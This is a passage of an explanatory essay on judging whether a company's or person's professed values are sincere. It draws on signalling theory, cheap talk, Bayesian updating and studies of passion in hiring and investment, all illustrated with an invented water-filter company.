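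A preregistered second experiment added eight new stories and had 967 participants. The effect appeared again in the original four stories but not in the new ones. Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest this happened because the good motives in the new stories were more extreme than the bad ones. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also excluded 41 percent of the responses, mostly because participants failed attention checks or took the test more than once. Across all twelve stories, people still expected the characters to behave worse than they said they would themselves.

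"Fallacy" is probably too strong a word for what the participants did. The story does not establish what the politician would do, so no answer can be wrong. And someone who has already planned to trick voters may be quite likely to hire the hacker.

Cynicism can persist because people seldom find out when it was mistaken. Fradera (2011) makes this point in *Cynicism is bad for business*, drawing on a research review by Chia-Jung Tsay and colleagues, *Naiveté and cynicism in negotiations and other competitive contexts* (2011). If the city trusts the filter company and gets cheated, it will remember, but if it turns down an honest offer, it may never learn what it missed. The review also covers the opposite mistake, failing to think about the other side's interests at all. An observer who decided to trust everyone a bit more would make that mistake more often.

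### Kindness disguised as a purchase

People sometimes present kindness as self-interest, rather than the reverse. In *Committing Altruism Under the Cloak of Self-Interest* (2002), John Holmes, Dale Miller and Melvin Lerner found that people gave more to a good cause when they got something small in return, such as a candle, than when they were only asked for a donation. The candle made the most difference when the cause was serious, which would not have mattered to people who only wanted candles. The researchers called this an "exchange fiction", in which buying a candle gives people an excuse to act on their sympathy without presenting themselves as charitable.

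Discounting would mislead an observer here. Someone who sees the candle will think it explains the payment, when the buyer may have wanted mainly to help and taken the candle as cover. Managers may have even more reason than candle buyers to use such cover, since they have to justify their spending to shareholders. When T.J. Rodgers listed morale, recruitment and publicity among the returns on his company's food donations, he may have been describing why it gave so much. Or his employees may have wanted to feed people, and he supplied a business reason that a believer in profit could accept. His explanation needs checking as much as Mackey's does, even though it is less flattering.

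### Corrections an observer can make

Most of these studies measured approval, trust or expectations. Only Heath compared people's guesses about motives with separate evidence of those motives, and his evidence was what people said about themselves. So the studies show that observers can be inconsistent and often suspicious, but not how often their suspicions are wrong. Observers' ratings may also be a poor guide to how they will act. *Nice to You, Nicer to Me* (Woods and Servátka, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments in which recipients rated a generous act as less generous if the giver stood to gain more from it than they did, but repaid the giver no less.

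It is therefore hard to say how much more trusting or suspicious an observer ought to be. Inconsistencies are easier to remove, most simply by judging identical acts by a rival and an ally by the same standard. Suppose a city councillor likes the filter company and dislikes its main competitor. Both give a thousand filters to the flooded town and invite reporters. If she thinks her favourite was being kind and the competitor was advertising, she should ask what she would have said if the names had been swapped. She may have a good reason for the difference, for example that the competitor left the last flooded town as soon as the reporters did. If she can't name a reason, she is only repeating what she thought of the companies before the flood. It would help to decide what would count as generosity before she finds out which company did what.

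Mulberry's rating depended on whether people compared him with a purer donor or with someone who gave nothing, so the councillor can also make both comparisons for every company. She can ask what the company would have done if it had cared only about the families, and what would have happened if it had given nothing. She should include companies that gave no filters, since they are easy to overlook.

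If a company gained from its gift, the councillor should next find out whether it gave for the sake of the gain. She could ask who called the television crews, and whether the managers had agreed to send the filters before anyone mentioned publicity. If she can't find out, she should leave the question open, since a gain that nobody sought is weak evidence of motive.

It also helps to separate disapproval of what people did from conclusions about why they did it. A company that boasts of its gift and hides the tax saving has misled people about the saving, and the councillor can hold that against it. But the managers may still have cared a great deal about the families, even if they were vain about the gift.

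Heath's results suggest that people guessing why others do their jobs can start by assuming that others' motives are like their own. A city engineer who took his job partly for the pension and partly because he likes clean rivers might begin by supposing the same of the filter company's engineers. The assumption is only a rough guide. In Heath's first study, it raised the average correlation between the students' guesses and the actual rankings from 0.05 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. It will probably work worse for people in very different positions, such as the company's owners. Finding out what somebody might enjoy about the work could improve the guess, since students in another of Heath's studies overestimated a classmate's interest in external rewards by less when the classmate's job appealed to them.

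Finally, suspicious observers can test their suspicions. If the company offers its test results, the engineers can write down what they expect to find, accept the offer and check a sample. If they do this whenever a mistake would do little harm, they will learn whether they tend to be too suspicious, which they would never discover by refusing such offers.

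## Weighing statements, costs and conduct

A city engineer who judges friends and rivals by the same standard still has to decide how strongly the filter company's mission statement and its safety rule each support the claim that it puts clean water first. Suppose the rule is that if one cartridge fails a lead test, the company scraps the whole batch, although the law would let it sell the rest. Suppose also that the rule cost more than it brought in last year.

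### A statement and a loss

The engineer can compare the explanation that the value governs the company's conduct with the explanation that only profit does, whether the managers know this or have fooled themselves. Evidence favours the first explanation if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the probability of the evidence under the first explanation by its probability under the second.

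Suppose she starts at even odds and then estimates how many companies of each kind would do what this one did. Her figures, like all the others about the filter company, are invented.

| What the company did | Probability if the value governs | Probability if only profit governs | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability that the value governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed a mission statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
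| Kept its safety rule at a loss | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

She gets the last column by multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.06 to 1 after the statement, which is 51 percent, and about 6.3 to 1 after the rule, which is 86 percent. The statement barely changes the odds because almost every company prints one. The rule raises them much more because few companies that cared only about profit would have kept it, though some might have, perhaps because they hoped for good publicity or hadn't noticed the loss.

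If the law required the rule, nearly every company of either kind would keep it, so the second ratio would be about 1 and her estimate would stay at 51 percent. If the company had dropped the rule, that ratio would be 40 to 90, and her estimate would fall to 32 percent.

The engineer needs a basis for her percentages. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, describes employers who learn such probabilities from experience. They hire people with a certain education, find out how productive they are, and revise what they expect of the next applicant. But the engineer may never find out which of the city's past suppliers were sincere. She can still try other figures. If she thinks the chances of keeping the rule were 50 and 20 percent, her estimate ends at about 73 percent, which is still a bigger change than any believable figures for the mission statement would produce.

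Her conclusion also depends on her starting estimate. A colleague who began by giving the company only a 10 percent chance of putting the value first would reach 41 percent on the same evidence. One who began at zero would stay there, like a determined cynic who explains away every sacrifice.

The same evidence is easy to count twice. Once a company has adopted a slogan, it will repeat the slogan everywhere, whether or not its motives are sincere, so the repetitions should not change the engineer's estimate. If she treated ten repetitions of the mission statement as ten separate facts, her estimate would rise to 63 percent.

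She also needs to know how the evidence reached her. Suppose keeping the rule threatened to lose the company money on five occasions, and its press office told her about one on which the managers kept it. If the occasions were independent, a company that cared only about profit would have a 41 percent chance of keeping the rule at least once, and one that put the value first would have a 99 percent chance. The ratio falls from 6 to about 2.4, so she should end up 72 percent confident that the company puts the value first, instead of 86 percent. Asking for the full list of occasions would be better than guessing.

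### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant called Sally, who knows how able she is, and a firm with one demanding job and one easy one. In the first example, an able Sally would be bored by the easy job and a less able Sally would hate the demanding one. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can simply ask her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it however able she is. She would claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

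Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between and found that talk can carry more information when the speaker's and listener's preferences are more alike.

Suppose the filter company reports to the city on how bad the lead problem in a district is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The company knows the true level, and the city thinks every level equally likely. The company wants the city to believe the problem is 10 points worse than it is, because the city would then buy more filters. A much larger exaggeration might persuade the city to build the treatment plant instead. An exact figure would be useless, because if the city knew the company added 10, it would subtract 10, and the company would then add 20.

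But the city can believe a vague report. Suppose the company says only "moderate" or "serious", which the city takes to mean below 30 and above 30. The city's best guess is 15 if it hears "moderate" and 65 if it hears "serious". If the true level is 20, the company wants the city to believe 30. "Moderate" misses that by 15 points and "serious" by 35, so the company tells the truth. If the true level is 40, it wants the city to believe 50, and "serious" comes closer, so it tells the truth again. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the city could not rely on even a vague report, because the company would always say "serious".

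A mission statement is like Sally's claim in the second example, because every company wants customers to believe it cares. The engineer's ratio for it is slightly above 1 only because some people won't say what they don't believe. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, treats cheap talk as one end of a range. Claims a listener can verify are at the other end, and speakers making them may withhold information but can't lie.

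The engineer can therefore give the company's word more weight on some subjects than on others. If the managers warn her that a cartridge won't fit the city's taps, she can believe them, since a mistake would cause them as much trouble as it would cause her. She has less reason to believe them about how often to replace the cartridge.

### When a pledge separates companies

When statements can't show whether a motive is sincere, the engineer can look for a costly signal, an act that informs observers because someone who lacked the quality in question would not benefit from it. Suppose filter companies can pledge to scrap every batch with a failed test. A company gains $10 million if customers believe it cares, and keeping the pledge costs $12 million. A sincere company also values the safer water itself at $5 million.

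| | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being believed | 10 | 10 |
| Value it places on the safer water | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of keeping the pledge | −12 | −12 |
| Total | 3 | −2 |

Only the sincere company pledges, so customers can tell the two apart. This requires the pledge to cost more than the benefit of being believed, but less than that benefit plus the value a sincere company places on the result. Here the cost has to be between 10 and 15.

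If customers come to care more about clean water and the benefit rises to 15, the sincere company gains 8 and the insincere one gains 3. Both then pledge, so the pledge no longer distinguishes them. If instead the benefit stays at 10 and the cost rises to 16, neither pledges. So a company's refusal to make a ruinous pledge is not evidence that its managers don't care.

The calculation also assumes that a company that pledges will have to pay for scrapping batches. Suppose it can instead collect the benefit of 10, quietly stop scrapping them, and lose only 1 when a journalist notices. An insincere company then gains 9 by pledging. Unless somebody can enforce it, a promise to do something expensive in ten years is also cheap talk.

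The idea comes from Spence's work on education. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else, the less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, so they take the wage of 1. The more productive workers would keep 1.25, so they study. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing. Spence points out that the workers needn't think of themselves as signalling, and the same is true of a manager who scraps a batch.

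In Spence's example, any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups equally well. A higher requirement within that range only costs the productive workers more. Similarly, a city that demands a bigger sacrifice than it needs wastes money that a sincere company could have spent on filters.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which honest signals can be stable even when they are free or benefit the signaller. The trade-off a signaller would face by sending a different signal keeps them honest. The paper argues against a belief about animals that is similar to one people sometimes apply to human acts, that a more expensive act must be more sincere.

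*Cooperating to show that you care*, an article on helping as a signal, describes two ways in which a signal can be worthwhile only for the honest. The first is that sending it harms them less, as when a good fighter is less likely than a poor one to get hurt in a fight. The second is that they benefit more from the response. Food benefits a hungry chick more than a full one, so begging may be worthwhile only for the hungry. The safety pledge works in the second way, since only a sincere company values the safer water. Publishing every laboratory result could work in the first way, because it would do very little harm to a company with good results but great harm to one whose managers have been hiding failures. A $20 million advertising campaign about clean water doesn't help distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones if it would earn either kind $30 million.

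### The price of a value

So far the engineer has compared a company that puts its value first with one that cares only about profit. Most managers probably have mixed motives, so it makes more sense to ask how much they would give up for the value.

Suppose the filter company kept its safety rule in a year when the rule cost it $2 million, and dropped it when the cost reached $5 million. The managers have shown that keeping the rule was worth at least $2 million to them but less than $5 million, so they place some value on clean water but don't put it above everything. Another conflict case, at $3 million, would narrow the range.

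Part of that worth may come from self-interest. If keeping the rule also brought the company goodwill worth $1 million, the value itself accounts for at least $1 million and less than $4 million. The engineer should also consider what the money bought. A loss of $2 million a year to protect ten thousand households comes to $200 each, and managers might refuse the same loss to protect fifty households without caring any less about each one. The loss should also be compared with the company's finances, since $2 million could be negligible for one company and half a year's wages for another. Managers who spend the shareholders' money give weaker evidence of sincerity than managers who give up their own bonuses.

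Stronger claims about values imply a willingness to give up more money. A company can truthfully say it cares about clean water if it would pay a modest amount for it. "We exist to bring clean water to everyone" implies that the managers would give up a great deal, perhaps most of their profit. A company that would give up at most $2 million for clean water may be sincere in the first claim and exaggerating wildly in the second.

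The city needs to know how much temptation the company can resist, because a partner that is reliable only when temptation is small can be worse than no partner. Suppose temptation is small for nine years, and the city gains $1 million in each of them. In the tenth year, the company hides a contamination problem to protect its sales, which costs the city $20 million. Over the ten years, the city loses a net $11 million. If the city looked only at the first few years, it would think the company completely trustworthy.

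### Helping without checking the cost

In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) give the example of colleagues asked to proofread a paper. Some agree at once, while those who first ask how many pages it has arouse suspicion. The researchers use a game to explain why.

1. A player receives an envelope that shows how much she would gain by cheating her partner. The amount is usually small but occasionally large.
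2. She decides whether to open it.
3. She cooperates or cheats.
4. Her partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, continues the relationship or ends it.

Suppose the relationship is worth 10 to her, and cheating would bring her 5 in nine cases out of ten and 40 in the tenth. If she can look without penalty, she will cheat when she sees 40. If her partner leaves anyone who looks, she can't cheat only when the temptation is large. The average temptation is 8.5, which is less than the relationship is worth, so she does better to cooperate without looking. Her partner can then rely on her even when cheating would bring her 40.

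In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with two experiments. In one, participants could find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers timed how long participants took to decide. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Others judged those who did so to be more trustworthy, and this judgment was correct.

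In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment with about 2,600 people in Britain, as part of a larger preregistered study. A participant with 10 pence could help someone whom another player had apparently cheated. Helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and the participant could check the cost before deciding. A second participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the first participant decided what share to return.

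When nobody could see whether they checked, 78 percent of participants did, compared with 69 percent when their partner would know. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7 percent of the money, while those who had checked returned 43.5 percent. So declining to check was a real but weak sign of trustworthiness, and some people seem to have declined only because their partner would know.

The evidence that observers trusted the non-checkers more was mixed. Observers entrusted non-checkers with 63.4 percent of their money and checkers with 60.6 percent, a gap that was not statistically significant on the usual test. A second statistical method gave some support for the difference, which was clearer among participants who had understood the rules well. In a separate experiment, Engeler and Raihani let helpers check how much good their help would do. Those who didn't check were not clearly more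 trustworthy than those who did.

Ignoring the cost to oneself can be a sign of commitment, but a company's directors usually ought to check costs, because they are spending other people's money and could bankrupt the firm. They can still show commitment by adopting a rule before they know what it will cost and then not reopening it each time it applies. If the plant manager scraps a failed batch at once, that is better evidence of sincerity than if the accountants first work out what the batch would sell for. Somebody should still check whether scrapping batches makes the water safer, because ignoring whether the recipients benefit suggests that the company has some other goal.

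### Which evidence to look for first

The engineer can't investigate everything, so she should start with the kinds of evidence that a company interested only in profit would find hardest to produce. The table ranks them roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | How a company that cared only about profit might produce it anyway |
|---|---|
| In a conflict case, it served the value at a loss | It misjudged the loss or expected a later gain |
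| It behaved better than similar companies that made no such claim | It already had richer customers or newer factories |
| It bound itself in advance | It promised what it would have done anyway, or left itself a way out |
| Its private records show the value deciding arguments | Managers expected outsiders to read them |
| It did good when it thought nobody would know | It expected somebody to find out |
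| It said that it cared | It paid a copywriter |

Conflict cases come first because they remove the ordinary selfish explanation. The engineer should look for several, including ones the company didn't mention, and try to find out what the managers thought at the time. If they expected the safety rule to save money but it lost $2 million, keeping it until the end of the year shows little about their motives.

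Often there is no conflict case, or nobody can work out what the selfish choice would have been. It then helps to compare the company with similar ones that made no such claim, because their conduct shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the filter company pledges to cut the lead that gets through its filters, and cuts it by 30 percent in three years. Four rivals with no pledge cut theirs by 28 percent, because all five companies bought the same new resin. If the companies were otherwise alike, the pledge can account for at most about 2 percentage points of the cut. Researchers have made such comparisons for real corporate pledges.

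A binding commitment is valuable because it makes a future conflict between the stated motive and self-interest harder to escape. The managers could deposit all test results with an independent laboratory that will publish them whatever the company wants, or sign a contract with a penalty for breaking the safety rule. The engineer should read the exceptions first, because a commitment that the board can cancel by a simple vote is worth little more than a statement, though cancelling it may attract attention.

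Private records are the best way to tell liars from people who have deceived themselves, but they rank below conduct here because managers may argue passionately for clean water in meetings and then vote to put sales first. Outsiders also seldom see these records unless a court orders the company to hand them over.

If someone thought nobody would see an act, they didn't do it to impress. Gambetta and Székely (2014), in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, studied generosity both as a sign, which people give off without knowing that others will judge them by it, and as a deliberate signal. Their participants first divided money with another person, without knowing what would come later. A company's old maintenance logs may contain signs of this kind. But such acts are hard to find and often small, and it also matters how a secret good deed came to light. An anonymous gift is more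 convincing if a journalist uncovers it after ten years than if the donor's press office leaks it after a week.

This order is only a starting point. An email in which the managers agree to hide a failed test would outweigh a minor conflict case that they handled well.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Companies with good intentions sometimes break their promises. Before the engineer treats a broken promise as a sign of insincerity, she should consider whether sincere managers would have broken it too.

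Sometimes people can't do what they promised. A company may have pledged to supply every village in a region and then lost its only factory to a fire. Managers who meant the pledge would probably have looked for another factory, told the villages early and delivered what they could. If the company never hired the staff or set aside the money the pledge required, the fire is a poor excuse.

Competition can also force managers to break a promise. If rivals sell untested filters at half the price, a company that keeps its safety rule may lose its customers to them, and more people will drink lead. The managers may then be right to relax the rule. But if competition is their real reason, the managers should usually welcome a law that binds every company. The filter company's chief executive fought a stricter limit on lead, so it is hard for her to blame competition unless she can point to a serious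 defect in the proposed law.

Others act under coercion. A court might forbid the company to release the city's test results, or the owners might threaten to replace any manager who does. The engineer can ask whether the managers objected, whether they gave up only what they had to, and whether they resumed their earlier conduct once the pressure ended. A threat from the owners may clear the managers, but it also shows that the owners, who have the final say, don't share the value.

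Some people also change their minds. New research might show that scrapping whole batches does nothing for safety. Dropping the rule would then be sensible, and the earlier promise could still have been sincere. Timing helps to distinguish a change of mind from a change of incentives. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a politician who opposes gay marriage until it becomes popular and then supports it. His new position suits him, so it is weak evidence of conviction. The filter managers' change of mind would be more believable if it came after the research, they announced it openly, and they also accepted findings that cost them money. They should also correct the claim on the box.

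A good excuse changes how likely sincere and insincere companies were to break their word. When the company dropped its rule, the engineer's estimate that it was sincere fell from 51 to 32 percent, because she thought only 40 percent of companies that put the value first would have dropped it. Suppose she then confirms that the bank was about to close the company, and decides that under such pressure 85 percent of those companies would have dropped the rule, and 95 percent of the others. Her estimate should return to about 49 percent, because the excuse cancels most of the evidence against the managers but adds none in their favour.

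Insincere managers make excuses too, so the engineer can't accept every excuse she hears. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which observers judge people's contributions without knowing whether circumstances excuse them. It suggests that observers who doubt someone's loyalty may demand a visible sacrifice, even if that person claims a legitimate excuse. This protects against cheats but is unfair to people whose excuses are true. She can avoid some of this unfairness by asking for evidence that would exist only if the excuse were true, such as the bank's letter.

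### How markers come to be copied

Once people know that observers rely on a particular sign of sincerity, insincere people have a reason to fake it. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* notes that people who intend to cheat can exploit any voluntary signal that cooperative people use to recognise one another.

A new tool can quickly make copying easy. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Employers had been more likely to contact workers whose cover letters closely matched the job description. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that wrote such letters with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Afterwards, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool,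 so workers who had made the effort themselves lost out too. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that could write similar letters, had come out a month earlier and may have contributed.

Workers whose earlier letters were less well matched improved the most, which reduced the differences employers had relied on. Employers turned instead to a score based on workers' past jobs and reviews, and its correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. The letters were evidence of skill and effort more than of good motives, but claims about values can lose their meaning in the same way. Track records are harder to fake than letters, but new workers and new companies don't have them, however sincere they are.

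Higher stakes encourage copying even if the technology stays the same. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game a measure. As the rewards for a high score rise, people's actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done anyway. Showing their actions to more observers can make the information worse for existing observers. If only the city looks at how quickly companies scrap failed batches, it may learn something. If a national magazine starts ranking companies by that speed, some will redefine "failed" to rank higher, and the city may learn less.

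Copying has limits. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), by the political scientist James Fearon, analyses contests between mimics, such as a teenager with a fake driving licence, and the people they hope to fool. In his model, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences.

Suppose it costs the city $50,000 to check whether a company is keeping its pledge, and discovering a false pledge saves the city $1 million. Checking then saves more than it costs, on average, if more than one pledge in twenty is false. When false pledges are more common than that, the city checks and companies find it risky to cheat. When they are rarer, the city stops checking and cheating increases, so the rate should settle at around 5 percent. If discovering a false pledge saved only $500,000, the city would tolerate a rate of around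 10 percent.

The engineer can make copying harder by checking a few pledges at random, without saying in advance which records she will ask for. She can also give more weight to what a company did before anyone judged it by that conduct. If the filter company was scrapping failed batches five years before customers had heard of the practice, its managers weren't doing it to impress them.

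## Judging professed passion in hiring and investment

Founders of new companies and graduates looking for a first job have no track record to check. Investors and employers have to choose among them anyway, and many look for passion. A founder tells investors that she wakes up thinking about clean water, and an applicant tells a water filter company that he has always loved chemistry. Both know their listeners hope to hear something like this.

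### Why investors and employers want passion

Starting a company means years of long hours and setbacks, so investors want founders who will keep going. *Communicating entrepreneurial passion* (Lucas, Kerrick and colleagues, 2016) reviews research suggesting that passionate entrepreneurs work longer, aim for more growth and persist when things go wrong. Experienced investors give passion more weight than novices do.

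Employers have a similar reason. Psychologists call interest in the work itself intrinsic motivation, and interest in what the work brings, such as pay or flexible hours, extrinsic motivation. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa (2020), in *Motivation Purity Bias*, report that intrinsic motivation strongly predicts performance. Jachimowicz (2019), in *The Dynamic Nature of Passion*, surveyed 422 employees of a technology company. Supervisors gave the best ratings to employees who persevered and felt as passionate about their work as they wanted to, though this combination explained only another 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

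People can be passionate about their work without having a prosocial motive. An engineer can love designing water filters without caring about the people who drink the water. Researchers who survey entrepreneurs ask about their passion for inventing, founding and developing businesses, which a founder could feel just as strongly about a cigarette company. An investor who correctly judges that the founder of a water filter company is passionate still doesn't know whether the founder puts clean water before profit.

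Employers looking for passion can also judge only what applicants show them. What they see is informative only if applicants who lack passion find it harder to appear passionate.

### How well investors detect it

Lucas and colleagues distinguish three things that people call passion. Felt passion is what the entrepreneur experiences. Displayed passion is what she shows, deliberately or not, through her words, voice and gestures. Perceived passion is what the investor infers from that display. A nervous founder may show less passion than she feels, a practised speaker may show more, and an investor may misread either.

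Lucas and colleagues asked 40 students on three entrepreneurship programmes how passionate they felt, to compare this with how passionate they seemed to others. One to five days later, the students pitched in competitions for prizes that included start-up money. The researchers filmed the pitches and cut a two-minute clip of each. Sixteen experienced investors and entrepreneurs watched the clips in small groups, and each group rated and ranked eight students.

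The correlation between the students' own ranking and the investors' ranking was only 0.26, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted both sets of scores into five grades. The grades matched for only a quarter of the 40 students, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing if all five grades were equally common. For 19 students, the grades were at least two apart.

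The researchers then looked at the students the investors had misjudged most, and concluded that the investors had mistaken speaking skill for passion. One student told the audience that what his team shared most was "our passion", and that they would start the business whatever grade they got. He ranked 25th for passion by his own account but 5th in the investors' view. Another spent nearly 40 seconds introducing his faculty mentor, then hesitated over the name of the company. He ranked 18th by his own account, and the investors put him last. A third had invented the technology he was pitching. One investor accepted this but said he "didn't seem super into it", apparently giving more weight to his two-minute pitch than to his work inventing the technology.

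The study is too small to show that investors can't detect passion at all. With 40 students, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one of about 0.5. The students' own answers are an imperfect standard, since people can flatter themselves or be wrong about what they feel. They also rated their passion for entrepreneurship in general, while the investors judged how the students came across in one pitch, sometimes in the part about finances. An investor who spends several days with a founder may do better.

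Lucas and colleagues advise entrepreneurs to work on their delivery. For example, instead of saying "Next I'll talk about financial projections", they could say they are excited to talk about them. This is sensible advice for founders whose nerves hide their excitement, but it works equally well for founders who aren't excited. If most founders follow it, investors will learn even less from hearing a founder say she is excited.

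### What a good display earns

Jachimowicz studied 177 pitches from the Canadian television programme *Dragons' Den*, in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. Raters watched each pitch in five-second segments and noted signs of passion such as gestures, an animated face and a varied tone of voice. Entrepreneurs who showed more of these signs were more likely to get an offer.

Gerdeman, in *Enjoying your job too much could actually be a problem*, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in expressed passion raised the likelihood of funding by 40 percent. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average pitch and one more animated than five in six. Jachimowicz gives the same figure, but it overstates the result. It comes from a model coefficient of 0.404, which describes the odds of an offer, not its probability. The odds rose by about 50 percent,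 and since 41 percent of the entrepreneurs got an offer, that would raise a typical entrepreneur's chance from about 41 to 51 percent.

That is still a useful advantage, but the display may not have caused all of it. Entrepreneurs with healthy sales may be livelier because they have good news, and investors may have been responding to the sales. The link also fell just short of statistical significance once Jachimowicz controlled for how authentic the entrepreneurs seemed. It held only when viewers thought the display suited the occasion, and they thought it unsuitable when one entrepreneur talked over the investors' questions.

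An experiment tested cause more directly by having 442 people read about a colleague. Those who read that he was excited to work on things that mattered to him were slightly more willing to help him than those who read about his drive to work (7.91 against 7.61 on a nine-point scale). Expectations also vary by job. People thought it more appropriate for consultants than for accountants to express passion, so an accountant who loves her work may get less credit for showing it.

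Jachimowicz told Gerdeman that "people are really good at spotting fake passion". The *Dragons' Den* study can't show this, because online viewers rated how authentic the entrepreneurs seemed but nobody measured what the entrepreneurs felt. Lucas and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary.

Two other studies give his remark some support. In *Authentic passion matters*, Singh, Kang and Ramani (2023) studied emotional labour, the effort people put into managing the emotions they display, among 62 presenters in a business plan competition. Judges who perceived passion thought more highly of the presenter and were more inclined to invest. This effect was stronger when the presenter did little emotional labour, which the researchers take as a sign of authentic passion. But a shy founder who cares deeply may also have to work to look enthusiastic, so effort doesn't prove that the feeling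 is missing.

*When Payment Undermines the Pitch*, a study in *Psychological Science*, found that people with a financial incentive to raise money for a cause seemed less sincere than people without one, and persuaded fewer others to donate. This happened only when the incentive implied a selfish motive. Fundraisers whose reward was a matching donation to the cause did as well as those with no incentive. So a selfish incentive can affect how sincere speakers seem on average, but this doesn't mean people can tell which of two founders is pretending.

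### Candidates who mention money

In 2017, a job applicant called Taylor Barnes emailed a start-up before her second interview to ask about pay and benefits. The hiring manager cancelled the interview, explaining that the company wanted people who showed "intrinsic motivation". One of the founders later apologised and offered her another interview.

Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa tell this story to introduce motivation purity bias, their term for a tendency to infer that candidates who express extrinsic motivation care less about the work itself. They tested it in four studies. In one, business students rated cover letters that other students had written. In the other three, participants judged candidates who were either mildly pleased or very enthusiastic about the benefits. One candidate, for example, said he was "happy" about them, while another said he was "super enthusiastic" and praised the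 flexible schedule and the bonuses.

| Who judged | What they judged | Effect on perceived interest in the work, in points on a five-point scale | Correlation with being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 business students | Cover letters | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| 302 people recruited online | Interview transcripts | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| 239 hiring managers | A filmed interview with an actor | −0.22 | 0.06 |
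| 247 hiring managers | An interview transcript | −0.22 | 0.00 |

In every study, judges thought candidates who cared more about pay or benefits were less interested in the work. The effect was small, and among the hiring managers it was barely statistically significant. Managers with long experience showed the effect as much as the others.

The evidence that these candidates lose jobs is weaker. Judges were less willing to hire people who seemed uninterested in the work, so Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa calculate that enthusiasm for benefits hurts candidates indirectly. But as the last column shows, only the people recruited online clearly hired such candidates less often. Across the four studies, the overall relationship between enthusiasm for benefits and hiring was close to zero.

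Assuming that a candidate who asks about pay cares less about the work is unkind and, according to the research that Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa review, mistaken. People who work partly for pay or status that serves their own long-term goals tend to be more interested in the work, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.80. In a pilot study, people who said they would mention pay or benefits in an interview were no greedier than others. Almost everyone needs a salary, so asking about it reveals very little about a candidate. Interviewers may still treat the question as revealing, especially since people already overestimate how much pay matters to others.

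Candidates who try to escape the bias by disparaging money may seem hypocritical. Yan, Chai and Yam (2024), in *Demeaning extrinsic motivation leads to increased perceptions of hypocrisy*, tested remarks such as that being motivated by money is "shallow and meaningless". Across ten studies (3,153 participants), speakers who made these remarks seemed more hypocritical and less likeable than those who openly praised such motives or criticised some other bad behaviour. The effect was stronger for speakers of high social and economic status and weaker for those with a strong sense of calling.

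These findings concern how speakers come across, so they don't show that people who scorn money secretly want it more. An interviewer should be as careful about calling such a candidate a hypocrite as about calling Barnes greedy. For candidates, saying nothing about money seems safest, as Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa reluctantly suggest. But anyone can keep quiet, so an interviewer learns nothing from silence either.

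### What employers ask of people they think are passionate

Seeming passionate can hurt employees even after they get the job. In *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020) found across seven studies and a meta-analysis that people judged poor treatment of workers, such as giving them demeaning tasks unrelated to their jobs, as more legitimate when they thought the workers were passionate. The researchers call this the legitimisation of passion exploitation.

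Suppose the filter company needs somebody to work unpaid on Saturdays. Its manager might ask the engineer who talks about clean water at lunch, and tell himself that she would probably have volunteered. An engineer who only pretended to care could make up a family commitment, but a sincere one may find it hard to refuse because she knows that children need the filters. She then loses her weekends because she cares, and the company saves the money it would have paid for the work.

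Her agreement would be some evidence that she cares, but it would not make the arrangement fair. If the Saturday work is valuable, the company can pay for it. An employer that asks applicants for passion and then pays them less because of it also gives sincere people a good reason to hide theirs.

### Replacing the question about passion

Suppose the city is hiring somebody to test the drinking water in schools for lead. Most of the work is dull, and some of the results will be unwelcome. If the interviewer asks "Are you passionate about clean water?", every candidate will say yes. She needs to know whether they will take the samples properly when nobody is watching and report a bad result when a head teacher wants a good one. She can ask about past choices instead:

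1. When did doing a job properly cost you something?
2. What else could you have done, and what would you have gained by it?
3. Who saw what happened, or what record would show it?

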